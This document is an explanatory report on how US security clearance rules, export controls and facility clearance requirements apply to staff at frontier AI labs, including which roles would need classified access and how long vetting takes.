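# Security clearances for staff at frontier AI labs

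## What is a security clearance, and why do AI labs fit the system badly?

A security clearance is a government's finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. Classified information is information that a government protects by law because its disclosure could damage national security. In the United States, a federal agency makes this finding after investigating the person's background, and only US citizens qualify.

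Successive presidents built this system for civil servants, the armed forces and defence contractors. It now also matters to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. By May 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). As the labs and the government work more closely, officials hold more information that lab staff could use, some of it classified. Many of the researchers who would use it are citizens of other countries.

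### The three levels

The levels come from Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009 and reproduced on the White House's *21st Century Government* page. An official with classification authority picks the level based on how much harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage" to national security, Secret if it is "serious damage" and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt between two levels, the lower one applies. A person cleared for one level is also eligible for access to information at lower levels.

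A Top Secret clearance does not by itself make someone eligible for access to intelligence sources and methods, certain special programmes or nuclear weapons data, each of which has its own access rules. The Department of Energy issues its own authorisations, called L and Q, for people who work with nuclear secrets.

### Three conditions for access

A clearance alone opens no document. Under *Executive Order 12968* (1995), published in the Federal Register, a person must meet three conditions before seeing anything classified:

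- **Eligibility.** An agency has investigated the person and reached a favourable decision. This is the clearance.
- **Need to know.** The person requires that particular information to do a particular job.
- **A signed non-disclosure agreement.** The usual one is Standard Form 312, a contract with the US government in which the signer promises never to pass classified information to an unauthorised person.

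The order applies to "employees", which it defines to include contractors, consultants, licensees and grantees. Officials decide eligibility at their discretion and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. No one is entitled to it, even with a senior title.

Need to know works differently, because whoever holds the information decides it for each request. The holder must check the identity, clearance and need of the person asking, according to the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government. More than 1.25 million people held Top Secret clearances in October 2019, Gardner and Landay reported for Reuters in *Fired US government workers with top security clearances were not given exit briefings*, but the clearance alone did not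 entitle any of them to browse Top Secret files. People also lose access to information when they no longer need it.

"Need to know" may be the hardest condition for an AI lab to satisfy. Executive Order 12968 ties it to "a lawful and authorized governmental function". The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is part of the Code of Federal Regulations and sets the rules for contractors, ties it to a classified contract or programme. Suppose a lab's security engineer wants to learn which foreign service is probing the company's network. The engineer is protecting private property, and an official has to decide whether this also assists a government function. However, the NISPOM leaves agencies free to grant access to individuals outside the contractor programme.

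A lab also cannot clear a large group of researchers in case they prove useful later. A contractor must keep its clearance requests to the minimum its work requires, and the NISPOM forbids using them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". This rule is awkward for a company whose staff move between projects every few months and which may not know what the government will want to tell it next year.

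When lives are in imminent danger, or in defence of the homeland, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible to receive it. The agency must keep the information and the number of recipients to a minimum, and the information stays classified afterwards. This exception could cover a warning to a lab about an attack in progress, if the attack were grave enough, but it would be a poor basis for a working relationship.

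### The citizenship rule and its exception

Section 3.1 of Executive Order 12968 limits eligibility to US citizens whose history shows, among other things, loyalty to the United States and freedom from conflicting allegiances. President Bush amended the order in 2008, but the citizenship rule remains. As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still lists the order among the legal authorities for the contractor rules.

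Naturalised citizens can qualify, and the NISPOM accepts a naturalisation certificate as proof of citizenship. The Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's security clearance that helped him access US's nuclear secrets, revoked* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that Huang, the Taiwanese-born chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, received a Q authorisation through Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2019 and that it was recently revoked. Huang's case shows that people who run technology companies can get clearances if they are citizens and have government work that requires one.

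Under the exception in section 2.6 of the order, an agency with compelling reasons may give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific programme, project or contract. The person may see nothing above the level the United States has decided it could release to that person's own country, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. An agency head or designated senior official can relax these requirements to further substantial national security interests.

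For contractors' staff, the exception takes the form of a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which goes no higher than Secret. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles the applications, states in *Limited Access Authorizations (LAA) for Non-U.S. Citizens* that non-citizens do not qualify for a clearance and that an LAA is not an eligibility. Contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access.

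### Who counts as foreign

Clearance law divides people into citizens and non-citizens. A researcher with a green card (permanent residence) who has lived in California for fifteen years is in the same category as a colleague who arrived last month on a work visa. The order's exception treats "immigrant alien" and "foreign national" employees alike.

Export law draws the line elsewhere. It matters inside a lab because releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. According to the *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents, and "protected persons" such as refugees and people with asylum. It covers everyone else, including students and visiting researchers, although much technology can be shared with them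 without a licence.

| Person | Eligible for a US clearance? | A foreign person under the deemed-export rule? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen, by birth or naturalisation | Yes, after a favourable investigation | No |
| Permanent resident | No; limited access by exception only | No |
| Refugee or asylum holder with protected status | No; limited access by exception only | No |
| Other foreign national, for example on a work visa | No; limited access by exception only | Yes |

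The two middle rows cause most of the confusion. A permanent resident is a "foreign national" for clearance purposes but not a "foreign person" under export rules. A lab can therefore give a permanent resident its export-controlled source code without a deemed-export licence and still be unable to take the same person into a Secret briefing.

### Government secrets and the lab's own secrets

In public debates about foreign staff at AI labs, people often conflate who may see government secrets with who may see the labs' models and code.

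Security clearances cover only government secrets. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. The information must also fall within a listed category, such as intelligence activities or scientific matters relating to national security. Officials may not classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security. A lab's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) may be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than many Secret documents, but if the company made them for itself, they are a trade secret rather than a state secret. The company decides which employees can access them, within the limits of employment and export law.

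Some of a lab's work can still be classified. Work it does for an agency under contract can become classified because the lab then produces it for the government. Nuclear weapons are a special case, because the legal definition of Restricted Data covers all data on their design and manufacture, no matter who produced it. A lab therefore has reason to take advice before testing whether its model can help design a nuclear weapon.

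The government has so far used export controls to restrict access to a lab's own models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign-person employees, and that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. The controls did not depend on clearances, so a clearance law open to every nationality would not have helped those employees.

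More such disputes seem likely. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a shift in which decisions about who may use these models move out of open politics and into national security. Labs may also start vetting their own staff in ways that resemble a clearance investigation. Just Security recommends this for the few people who could move raw model weights, using criteria adapted from the government's. Passing would mean that the lab trusted an employee with its own property, but it would not make the employee eligible to see classified information.

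Conversely, a cleared policy adviser in a lab's Washington office may have no access to model weights and no need for it. DCSA also warns that an LAA cannot serve as an export authorisation, so a non-citizen on a classified project may need both.

### Why a lab is unlike a defence contractor

A traditional defence contractor wins a classified contract and then staffs it with people who hold clearances or can get them, so it considers citizenship in hiring from the start. Frontier labs first hired worldwide for research ability and took on classified work later.

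AI companies do not publish how many of their staff are non-citizens. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. This is at best an upper bound on the share who are ineligible for clearances, since it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 workers sponsored by Anthropic for H-1B visas, a common visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. This count excludes permanent residents and holders of other visas, and some of the 219 may have left the company. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic,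 Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and that staff often move between rival companies.

Labs have also tended to share information freely internally. At OpenAI, anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many company projects, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. The company has begun to change this, and in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders and foreign states. Still, a research culture in which colleagues read each other's work by default is close to the opposite of need to know, which requires anyone holding a document to have a reason to share it.

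Classified work is also a small part of what an AI lab does. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a separate cloud deployment for classified use, with cleared engineers helping the government and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". This arrangement needs some cleared employees but not a cleared company, and most of the research that produces the models happens outside it. That same month, OpenAI was advertising for an *Industrial Security Lead* (2026) to help develop its programme of secure facilities, a function that an established defence contractor would have had for decades.

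Slow processing makes the mismatch worse. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) lists clearances among four critical barriers to bringing outside experts into government during an AI emergency. Clearances take too long to obtain in a crisis, and the work will often require ones that only citizens can get.

### A team of ten

In a hypothetical team at a US frontier lab, ten researchers work on one unreleased model and share its code. Five are US citizens. The other five come from Britain, Canada, France, India and China, one national of each, and none of them is a US permanent resident or has protected status. The even split is for convenience and is not an estimate for any real lab.

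An agency now offers the team a Secret briefing on an attempt to steal the model. Each of the five citizens can apply for a clearance, but they cannot attend until it is granted, they have signed the agreement, and an official has accepted that they need the briefing. The other five can ordinarily attend only through the exception for non-citizens. That exception depends on what the United States would release to each person's country, so the British researcher and the Chinese researcher could get different answers about the same briefing, even if their jobs are similar.

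Meanwhile, all ten can open the model's code because the lab allows it. A Commerce Department letter like the one of June 2026 could immediately take that access away from the five foreign nationals without affecting the five citizens. If the Canadian then got a green card, the export restriction would no longer apply to her, but she would still have to become a citizen to get a clearance.

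## What would lab staff use classified information for?

Most researchers at a frontier lab could do their jobs without seeing classified information. It would mainly be useful to the security team, the staff who test models for dangerous abilities, and the engineers who run models for the government. Some of them would need a few briefings a year, and others would need access every working day.

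### Spies and hackers targeting the lab

An intelligence agency that reads a foreign service's messages may learn of an attack on a lab before the lab does. It could then tell the lab which accounts to close or which supplier's software to stop using. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, already gives such help to other industries. The Washington Times (2024) reported an example from Jami Wise, an NSA official. The agency knew that attackers were targeting a capability that one company offered, so it bought one of the devices for its experts to examine and worked with four companies to reduce the threat.

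On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the agencies to develop similar partnerships with AI companies. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to do so with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence
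- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses
- help with personnel vetting
- joint security research that companies cannot do alone
- stronger physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support similar to what defence suppliers receive.

The word "may" leaves the choice to the agencies, and the section does not mention clearances, so a lab could join and receive only unclassified warnings. The section also doesn't define the vetting help. An agency might check a job applicant's name against its records and answer yes or no, and nobody at the lab would see classified information. If the agency explained why it was worried about a current employee, at least one person on the lab's insider-risk team would probably need a clearance.

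The 120 days ran out on 3 October 2026, and the agencies do not appear to have announced a partnership with any lab under section 4(c). On 1 October, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was still urging deeper collaboration with industry and discussing pilot projects (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported on 5 October that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber defence agency, had no visible role in the government's latest AI security project. The NSA has renamed the office responsible for the partnerships, formerly the AI Security Center. The office's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center* (NSA), invites industry to work with the agency but names no lab. Partnerships may still exist, since intelligence agencies often keep such relationships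 quiet.

A political dispute could also affect a lab's access. The White House memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for listed reasons, including threat intelligence sharing.

### The pilot in S. 4615

S. 4615, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, would set firmer rules for sharing threat intelligence. Under section 701, the NSA's AI Security Center would have to start a three-year pilot within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The NSA could brief developers one at a time or together, but could not choose participants in a way that gave one company a commercial advantage.

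The bill's definition of threat information covers the work of several teams in a lab. Staff who investigate misuse could use information about foreign adversaries using the lab's products for propaganda, hacking, weapons design or surveillance. The security team would act on signs of a break-in. The definition also includes distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of the lab's model, and sabotage of training data or software. A warning about sabotaged data might be of little use until it reached the engineers who assemble the data, some of whom are likely to be foreign nationals.

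The U.S. Congress bill defines "cleared industry personnel" as people who work for or represent a "covered person" and have a suitable clearance and a proven need to know. It creates no new route to a clearance, so the citizenship rule would still apply. However, it defines a clearance loosely, as "an authorization to access classified information". A lawyer could argue that a Limited Access Authorization meets this definition, even though the Defense Department does not treat one as a clearance.

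A covered person must meet three conditions:

- be a US citizen
- develop, deploy or operate AI models or the critical infrastructure behind them
- provide those services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department.

This definition requires citizenship, which people have and companies ordinarily do not, yet it implies that a covered person has employees. If the drafters meant companies, they have not explained what makes a company a citizen. The third condition would also exclude a lab with no intelligence or defence customers, even if foreign spies were targeting it heavily.

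Participants could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity against US AI systems. They would need the NSA's permission to pass it to anyone except other covered persons and intelligence agencies. Read literally, this rule could stop a lab from giving even a declassified warning to its own foreign staff. Congress could fix this with a sentence allowing participants to share unclassified material with any employee who needs it.

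### Nuclear, biological and chemical tests

Developers test whether a model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and staff could use classified information to choose the questions and grade the answers. A model's explanation of a nuclear weapon component may sound confident, but only someone who knows the classified design can tell whether it is right. A lab physicist without access to that design may also not know which questions are worth asking.

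One solution is for the government to assess the model's answers. Anthropic has worked on nuclear safeguards with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear warheads. In this kind of arrangement, government specialists can question the model and then give the lab a list of warning signs that reveals no weapon designs. The lab's engineers can use the list to build a classifier, a filter that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones about topics like energy or medicine.

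The engineers who build the filter do not need the designs. A lab might still want one or two people with an L or Q clearance from the Energy Department, who could discuss why a particular answer alarmed the specialists. They would be busiest in the weeks before a major release and when the lab changed its safeguards.

Chemical and biological tests depend less on secrets, because much of the relevant science is published in journals and no equivalent of Restricted Data covers it. Government assessments of what a terrorist group could achieve may still be classified. In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden ordered a roadmap for classified tests of whether models could help create chemical and biological threats (RAND, *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety*, 2024). The agencies had 210 days to write it and had to consider how to stop other countries from mistaking the tests for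 weapons development. President Trump rescinded the memorandum with NSPM-11, which contains no equivalent instruction, so it is unclear how many classified chemical and biological tests a lab should now expect.

### The classified cyber benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials.

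The order also provides for a voluntary arrangement with developers. The White House completed it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

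Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a lab may learn its result or hear nothing (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the label is not voluntary and rests on a benchmark "you can't see or contest". He is right that the order gives developers no appeal, but it lets them talk to the government before the label is final, and a lab with cleared staff could get more from that conversation.

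The lab's staff would need different amounts of detail:

- **The manager planning the release** needs only to know whether the model is over the threshold. The NSA could probably make that answer unclassified.
- **The safeguards team** needs to know which abilities took the model over the threshold. Finding unknown software flaws and running a long attack without human help may call for different protections.
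- **The lab's evaluation engineers** have the best case for seeing the tasks themselves. A model's score depends heavily on the tools and instructions that testers give it, and the engineers who built the model may notice that a poor setup has hidden an ability.

The NSA has a good reason to keep its benchmark tasks from the evaluation engineers. If the tasks reached the company's training data, later models could score well because they had seen the answers, and the benchmark would no longer measure their ability. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the tasks could learn which attacks worry the United States most. As a compromise, one or two cleared engineers could inspect the setup on a government computer without taking any tasks away. They would be needed for perhaps a few days for each major model.

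Unclassified test results may also be getting scarcer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) concerns reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. If those reports are correct, labs would have fewer public results to compare with a classified judgement about their own models.

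### Work on classified networks

Engineers who install and repair a model inside a classified network need classified information most often. When the model fails, they may have to read the request that caused the failure, which may contain intelligence or military plans. They need a clearance at the level of the network and may use it every day. A summary of the request cannot replace this access, because it may leave out the detail that caused the failure.

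The number of such jobs depends on how an agency uses the model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) distinguishes three possible arrangements: the NSA could use a model through a service the company controls, run a copy inside a government environment, or obtain access to test the security of classified networks. A company-controlled service might need few cleared employees, as long as no classified data entered it. A copy inside a government environment needs maintenance staff, who may come from the lab, the agency or a contractor.

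The NSA is already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense One. The agency is reportedly using the model to test the defences of US military networks and evaluating its ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A lab engineer who helped with the work on foreign networks could learn what the United States plans to attack, which is among the most sensitive information an intelligence agency holds. The report does not establish that any Anthropic employee has seen such material.

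NSPM-11 is likely to increase demand for these engineers. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A lab would therefore need officials' approval for each significant change to the government's version of its model, and it would help to have someone at the lab who could discuss the classified uses that the change might disrupt.

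Safety researchers also have a case for access, though a weaker one. A model may behave differently when its users are planning military operations than when they are writing business software, and a lab cannot study failures it never sees. OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, for instance, provides for cleared safety researchers. But researchers could usually work from selected examples, and an agency might be able to remove the classified details from many of these before sending them to the lab.

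### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In the other cases the government holds the secret, but in late 2026 the labs found one themselves. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

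The companies reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. Their statement does not mention clearances or classification. The discoveries were the companies' own rather than government secrets, so researchers of any nationality could have made them without a clearance.

To respond, government officials would want to work out which military systems use the affected methods and whether a foreign service already knows of the weaknesses. Their conclusions would very likely be classified, perhaps at Top Secret. A foreign national who had discovered a weakness could then explain it to the NSA but couldn't be told the agency's assessment of it. The agency might miss an error in that assessment as a result, because the discoverer may be the person best placed to notice it.

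If officials ask a lab to stop a line of research, its leaders may need classified information to understand why. This need should be rare, but it could be urgent. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports on a closed-door NSA effort to slow AI work on encryption and likens it to a secret regulatory regime. At least one leader would need a clearance to hear a classified reason for such a request, and would benefit from having a cleared cryptographer judge whether the reason was sound.

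### Could most warnings be unclassified?

A sceptic could reply that labs need better warnings, which do not require more clearances. A security engineer can block an attack without knowing which spy or satellite revealed it. On this view, the government should remove details of its sources from a warning and send the rest to anyone who can act on it.

Recent practice gives the sceptic considerable support. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, which ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* summarises. The agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. They described how the companies hid their location and bought subscriptions in bulk. They also told US labs to look for signs such as unusual ratios of subscriptions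 to usage, and suggested subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. Because the advisory was public, engineers of any nationality could act on it immediately without a clearance.

The government handled the encryption problem similarly. On 2 December the NSA warned publicly that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current systems. According to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press story, eight large technology companies backed the official advice to move to the new standards. Organisations could begin the move without learning what the weaknesses were. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details. He did not say whether the briefing was classified, and it could have been covered by an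 ordinary confidentiality agreement instead.

The sceptic's argument is weaker in three situations. The first is when the warning itself would expose the source. If a foreign service has recruited one employee and only a handful of people know it, even a short unclassified message naming the employee could reveal how the United States found out.

The speed of warnings also matters. The distillation advisory described activity going back to at least late 2024, almost two years before it was published. The agencies may have warned the labs privately in the meantime. Preparing a document that is safe to publish takes time, and attackers can learn from it which of their methods to change. Private unclassified warnings would avoid some of the delay.

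Finally, a lab may need to see the evidence before it does something expensive. A lab can close a few hundred suspicious accounts on the government's word because doing so costs little. Halting a training run or replacing a major supplier could cost far more, and a chief executive would reasonably ask how sure the agencies were and why.

The bill in the U.S. Congress allows both approaches. It would require the NSA to write procedures to "tailor, sanitize, or downgrade" intelligence for the companies. One method is the tear line, which separates the sensitive part of a report from a version that more people can read. Another is to use cleared staff. This seems the right balance for threat warnings, which would be unclassified by default, with a few cleared people at each lab to receive the exceptions and, where they can, turn them into instructions for everyone else. The sceptic's argument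 does not apply to work inside classified networks, where staff need access to the system itself.

### Which roles need what

The government has not published levels for most of these uses. The levels and frequencies below are estimates based on the kind of information involved.

| Role at the lab | What the person would need | Likely level | How often | Would an unclassified version do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
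| Security lead and incident responders | Who is attacking, by what means, and how strong the evidence is | Secret, sometimes Top Secret | Monthly; daily during an attack | Often |
| Insider-risk lead | Concerns about a named employee or applicant | Secret or Top Secret | A few times a year | Only for a yes or no |
| Misuse investigators | Which foreign groups are abusing the model, and how | Up to Secret | Monthly | Usually |
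| Chief executive and a deputy | The reasons for a costly or urgent request | Up to Top Secret | A few times a year | Sometimes |
| Nuclear test lead | Why specialists found an answer dangerous | L or Q authorisation | Before major releases | Partly; a list of warning signs may be enough |
| Chemical and biological test lead | Government assessments of what attackers could do | Secret | Before major releases | Often |
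| Cyber evaluation engineers | How the NSA set up its benchmark, and which abilities crossed the threshold | Secret or Top Secret | A few days per major model | For the result, but probably not for the tasks |
| Engineers on classified networks | Direct access to the system and its data | The level of the network | Daily | No |
| Safety researchers on government projects | Examples of the model failing in use | The level of the network | Weekly or monthly | Sometimes |
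| Cryptography researchers | The government's assessment of a weakness they found | Probably Top Secret | Rarely | For fixing systems, but not for checking the assessment |
| Most other researchers and engineers | Instructions for a fix | None | Occasionally | Yes |

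## How does a US citizen at a lab get cleared, and how long does it take?

A US citizen at a lab cannot apply for a clearance on their own. Ordinarily, a government body must have a reason to share classified information with the company, and officials must vet the company and its senior managers as well as the employee. According to the latest official figures, vetting the employee takes an average of about six and a half months for Secret and eight months for Top Secret.

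### Finding a sponsor

The company cannot apply for itself either. Under the contractor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. The company must also need classified information for a legitimate government purpose.

An agency can sponsor a company without buying anything from it, because the rules treat a licence, grant or other agreement as a "classified contract" if the company needs classified information to carry it out. An agency that tests a lab's models might therefore be able to sponsor the lab under a testing agreement, if the lab's staff needed classified information for the tests.

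DCSA was rejecting 53 percent of sponsorship packages in March 2023, according to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a recruitment site's guide. The rate may have changed since. The same site's *Getting a Facility Clearance* lists the lack of an obvious need for classified access among the main reasons for rejection.

An agency can avoid the company step by hiring a lab employee as a consultant and clearing that person under its own procedures. But the consultant would work for the agency and could not share what they learned with uncleared colleagues.

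### Clearing the company and its managers

A contractor's employees cannot see classified information until the company has a facility clearance. To get one, the company must be organised under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Google DeepMind's London research arm could not hold a US clearance, so a US part of Google would have to.

The company must also fill three posts with people cleared to the same level as the company:

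- **The senior management official** has ultimate authority over the company's operations and remains accountable for security.
- **The facility security officer** supervises the protection of classified information.
- **The insider threat program senior official** runs the programme for detecting employees who might misuse their access.

One person can hold more than one of the three posts, but every holder must normally be a US citizen, so a lab with a foreign chief executive may struggle to get the whole company cleared. It could put its classified work in a subsidiary run by a US citizen. DCSA would assess the two companies separately and decide whether the parent also needed a clearance.

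DCSA can require other influential directors and executives to get clearances, or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. The board must affirm that an excluded person cannot harm the company's classified work. This could be true of a foreign co-founder who only does basic research, but the board would struggle to affirm it for someone who decides which models the government receives.

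A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval to store classified documents. A lab without storage could send its cleared staff to read documents at a government site. Building a secure facility takes much longer. In the March 2026 minutes of NISPPAC, the government's advisory committee on contractor security, industry representatives put the wait for accreditation at 12 to 18 months (NISPPAC, 2026). DCSA gives no typical time for the facility clearance itself.

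### Foreign ownership, control or influence

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign party has the power to affect its management in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The power can count even if nobody has used it. A company under FOCI that applies for clearance cannot receive classified information until it has dealt with the problem to the government's satisfaction.

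The company discloses its foreign ties on a form called the SF 328. Officials consider the size of the foreign stake, whether a foreign government is behind it, any record of espionage against the United States, and the sensitivity of the information the company would see. The remedy depends largely on how much power the foreign party has:

| Foreign party's position | Possible remedy | Effect on the company's access |
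|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | A board resolution that keeps the shareholder away from classified information | Normally none |
| Has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | A security control agreement, with at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director | None |
| Effectively owns or controls the company | A special security agreement, which leaves the owner a minority voice on the board | Top Secret and some other categories generally require a finding that access is consistent with national security |
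| Effectively owns or controls the company but gives up its votes | A proxy agreement or voting trust, in which approved US citizens vote the shares | None |

If a foreign government's investment fund owns 3 percent of a lab and has no board seat, a board resolution may be enough to address the foreign ownership. If the fund later gains the right to appoint a director, the lab would probably need a security control agreement.

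Foreign influence can also come through loans and sales. If a lab relied on a foreign government to finance its data centres, officials could ask it to change the loan, find other income or separate the team doing classified work.

A lab's overseas research arm may bring foreign contracts and managers who work for both companies, and the lab would have to keep classified information out of the systems the companies share. Owning the arm does not in itself put the lab under foreign control, because the lab controls the arm.

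The disclosures can be a lot of work. At the March meeting, industry representative Jane Dinkel said that one question on the SF 328, about agreements with foreign persons, was so broad that companies spent months gathering details of irrelevant commercial arrangements. A lab with business customers worldwide could face the same task. Companies also have only 30 days to report significant changes in their foreign ties, which could be difficult for a lab that often raises money abroad.

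### The questionnaire and the investigation

The employee proves their citizenship, gives fingerprints and completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about their relatives, foreign contacts, finances, drug use, and past homes and jobs. The company's security officer checks that the form is complete but may not share the answers within the company or use them for anything else. A lab that wants to do its own vetting must therefore collect the information separately.

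The lab can start the process before a new employee arrives if the person has accepted a written job offer. The person must start work within 45 days of receiving the clearance. A security manager might be willing to wait for clearance before starting, but a researcher with several offers may take another job.

A Top Secret clearance requires a deeper investigation than a Secret one. Investigators use automated record checks where they can and may interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and colleagues. Some agencies also require a polygraph. The government pays, even for contractors' employees, and a first Top Secret clearance costs it more than $5,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

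### The decision

DCSA is responsible for 85 percent of federal clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Its officials apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which has 13 guidelines. They cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- sexual behaviour, personal conduct and criminal conduct
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
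- handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

Officials consider the whole person, including how serious and recent any problem was and whether it is likely to happen again. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals told NISPPAC that about 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. This figure may overstate a new applicant's chances. It includes people who already had clearances and leaves out those who never applied because they expected to fail.

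Four issues are especially likely to come up at an AI lab.

**Past drug use.** SEAD 4 sets no fixed waiting period after drug use. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others may disregard use from several years ago. Agencies often treat illegal drug use in the previous 365 days as disqualifying, even if it was marijuana use that state law allowed. Federal law bars clearances for current unlawful users and people with addictions. Lying about past use on the form is a crime, and it can lead an agency to deny a clearance that it would have granted despite the drug use.

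**Foreign relatives.** Officials ask whether a foreign government could use a relative to pressure the applicant. The answer depends on the country, the relative's work and how close the relative is to the applicant. A naturalised researcher whose parents are retired in Toronto would probably be cleared more easily than one whose parents work for a state laboratory in Beijing. Long-standing ties to the United States count in the applicant's favour.

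**Foreign assets.** A bank account or flat abroad matters if someone could use it to influence the applicant. A small inherited flat is unlikely to sway an engineer with millions of dollars in US savings, but a large stake in a foreign AI company could be a serious problem.

**Dual citizenship.** A US citizen can hold another nationality and still get a clearance. Hiding a foreign passport, or failing to use a US passport to enter or leave the United States, counts against the applicant.

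### How long it takes

DCSA's latest figures for contractors' employees, which ClearanceJobs reported after the committee's next meeting, are averages over all first-time cases:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| **Total** | **197 days** | **243 days** |

Deciding whether to grant a clearance now takes longer than the investigation. DCSA had worked through a large backlog of investigations, which sent many finished files to the officials who make the decisions. In March, those officials had a backlog of about 9,000 Secret and 3,000 Top Secret cases.

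It is hard to tell how much the total time has changed. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret in the last quarter of 2025, but those figures cover only the fastest 90 percent of cases.

Government-wide figures look better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) projected 82 days for the Secret tier and 146 for the Top Secret tier in April to June 2026, against targets of 40 and 75. These figures also leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that they include many military recruits, which makes them a poor guide for contractors.

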